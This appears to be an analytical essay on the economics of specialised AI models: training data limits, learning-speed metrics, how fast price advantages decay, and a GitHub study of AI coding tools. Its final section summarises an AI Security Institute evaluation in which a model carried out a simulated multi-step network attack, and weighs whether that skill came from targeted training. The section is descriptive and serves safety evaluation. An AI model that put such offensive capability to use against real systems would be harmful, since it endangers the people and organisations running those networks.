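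Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a more basic objection, which applies even if automated researchers are very good. He argues that most things take practice to do well, and that often no record of that practice exists. The internet holds a lot of working code, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help without relevant data.

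Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a researcher who doesn't understand a job can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on one SWE-bench test. Simulations also can't supply information that doesn't exist until people act, such as customers' choices about a product nobody has offered them yet. Reed therefore expects AI to become excellent at most work only through use in real businesses, which would give much more power to companies that own records of such work.

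He admits that part of this is a guess, and he may underestimate how much automation could lower the other costs of specialising. Bridgewater's team, for example, used a model to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong, so that investors had fewer to check. An automated researcher could presumably improve on this, and could also write the environments, tune the training and test the results. That would make specialising cheaper, but it would still require access to the work and somebody to judge whether it went well. A hospital, for example, would still have to wait to learn whether its patients recovered.

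AI systems in use could also collect the missing experience. Patel describes an idea from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which many specialised agents learn from doing jobs and send what they learn to a central model. Each agent would learn the habits of its workplace, and the central model would keep whatever was useful elsewhere. But customers would have to agree to share that experience, and Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters would have good reasons to refuse.

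Forecasters disagree more about method than about dates. Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at about 90 per cent, and thinks it will probably come much sooner. Patel expects AI that can do nearly all knowledge work within one or two decades. He thinks AI companies could earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all such work, and that AI may take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

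More environments will not necessarily bring either date forward. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* argues that laboratories have always moved money towards whatever works best, so the growth in environments is already part of the trend that forecasters extrapolate. Progress would exceed the trend only if environments were much better value than earlier investments. The post also points out that models will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, which suggests that costs will fall gradually.

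### Speed of learning as a measure

If learning on the job matters, it makes sense to measure it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would judge an AI system by how quickly it acquires new skills, since the list of possible skills has no end. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they propose replacing artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do.

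They also argue that the best systems will be specialists, because capacity used for one task is unavailable for another, and training on several tasks together can make a model worse at each. For example, they expect one AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best for every problem.

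That theorem is weak evidence about the economy, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern. Real jobs share language, arithmetic and physical objects, so learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, and that a large model can send different inputs to different specialised parts. Much of their argument is therefore compatible with a single product that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry. General models also overtook o1-ioi and AlphaProof, so concentrating on one task does not guarantee a lasting lead.

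Their measure is more useful than their prediction, but it needs some additions. It has to include a standard to reach, because speed means little without one. Generalist's robot model averaged 83 per cent success after five minutes of demonstrations, but a factory owner who needs 99 per cent would want to know how long it takes to reach that. The measure also has to include the cost of expert labels and failed attempts, because a system that learns quickly could still be expensive.

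Previous training is a harder problem. A model that has practised on a copy of Slack will seem to learn a new office messaging program very quickly, and a laboratory could buy such practice for $2,000 a task. An earlier definition of intelligence by the AI researcher François Chollet, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, takes account of a system's prior knowledge and experience. A fair test would use work that no developer could have anticipated, such as procedures that a business has never shared.

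### How long a price advantage lasts

A specialist can still be worth building if it is much cheaper to run than a general model. But general models are also getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance on benchmarks was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If a specialist's own running cost stays the same, its price advantage lasts

months = 12 × ln(price advantage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

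where ln is the natural logarithm. Bridgewater's fourteenfold saving would last 14 to 20 months.

| Price advantage at the start | Prices fall 10 times a year | Prices fall 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5.3 times (Composer 2 against GPT-5.4 in the earlier coding example) | 9 months | 12 months |
| 13.8 times (Bridgewater) | 14 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 34 months |

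The total saving shrinks even more than these dates suggest, because the advantage gets smaller every month. The invented fund would spend $100,000 a year running a frontier model, and at constant prices Bridgewater's ratio would save it about $93,000 every year. If the general model's price falls fivefold each year, the specialist saves only about $46,000 in total before its advantage disappears. If the price falls tenfold each year, the total is $32,000. At $200 an hour, those savings would pay for 160 to 230 hours of expert time over the life of the system, compared with about 460 hours in the first year alone at constant prices.

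These figures assume that the general model can do the job well enough. Bridgewater's model was more accurate than GPT-5.5 as well as cheaper, and a fall in price would not close the accuracy gap. The fund might therefore keep using the specialist long after the price advantage has gone. It might also switch to a newer general model that is more accurate, even while that model still costs more. The rate of 5 to 10 times comes from public benchmarks, and prices may fall more slowly for the same quality of work on a private task.

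An owner can renew a specialist's advantage by retraining a newer open-weight model on the old labels, but someone has to do the training and testing each time. This is manageable for one specialist, but a company with 1,000 of them, each with a fourteenfold advantage, would have to rebuild roughly 600 to 860 every year. At that scale, automating the work of specialising matters more than making any one specialist slightly better.

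### More code, and slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for the economic effects of specialising because laboratories have trained models on it so heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterwards.

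Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The amount of finished software rose much less.

| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
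| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that extra code can't replace any human effort at all. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weight on each input, is

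output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26 per cent, so an even better code-writing specialist would add very little. A system that shortened review would add much more.

This is a serious problem for forecasts that count automated tasks. Barnett calculated as if work were a list of tasks to automate one at a time, but the value of automating one task depends on how quickly people can do the rest. If AI learns to do the review as well, the bottleneck could disappear quickly, though the study can't show when that will happen.

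Buyers haven't obviously benefited from the extra releases either. The team looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

The study is observational, so developers may have adopted AI just as they started a busy period. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on tools without AI. They could not see most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits may be larger. They also cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent slower. That trial used older tools, but its result is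 another reason not to measure useful work by the amount of code.

### A dangerous skill without a specialist

People might hope that specialising AI for attacks on computer networks stays expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it released only to selected organisations because it can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

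Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at separate expert-level security problems, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The simulated network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had given the model access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

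Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at least $2,500 at the model's list price of $25 per million input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. With three in ten attempts succeeding, each completed attack would cost over $8,000, about twice as much as 20 hours of a professional's time at $200 an hour. If prices fall as fast as Gundlach's team estimated, a completed attack would cost less than $1,700 a year later.

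It is unclear how much special training this ability required. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that the skill came from its training in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, specialising it cost almost nothing, and a laboratory could create a dangerous specialist unintentionally by training a model to program better.

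In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on his blog, Millidge suggests instead that Mythos was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and that this accounts for most of the improvement. He points out that such attacks suit reinforcement learning almost perfectly. He offers this explanation as a hypothesis, without inside knowledge of the training. Only Anthropic knows what the training included, so we can't tell from this case how far coding skills transfer.

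Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on a range of security benchmarks, and that its release led to no catastrophe. This somewhat eases concern about the immediate danger, but not about the cost of acquiring the skill, because a second laboratory reached a similar level within months.

The two explanations have different consequences for safety. If the skill needs special training, a laboratory can leave that training out, though someone else might add it to an open-weight model. If the skill comes with general ability, leaving security tasks out of training will not prevent it, so the laboratory has to rely on testing each new model and controlling who can use it.
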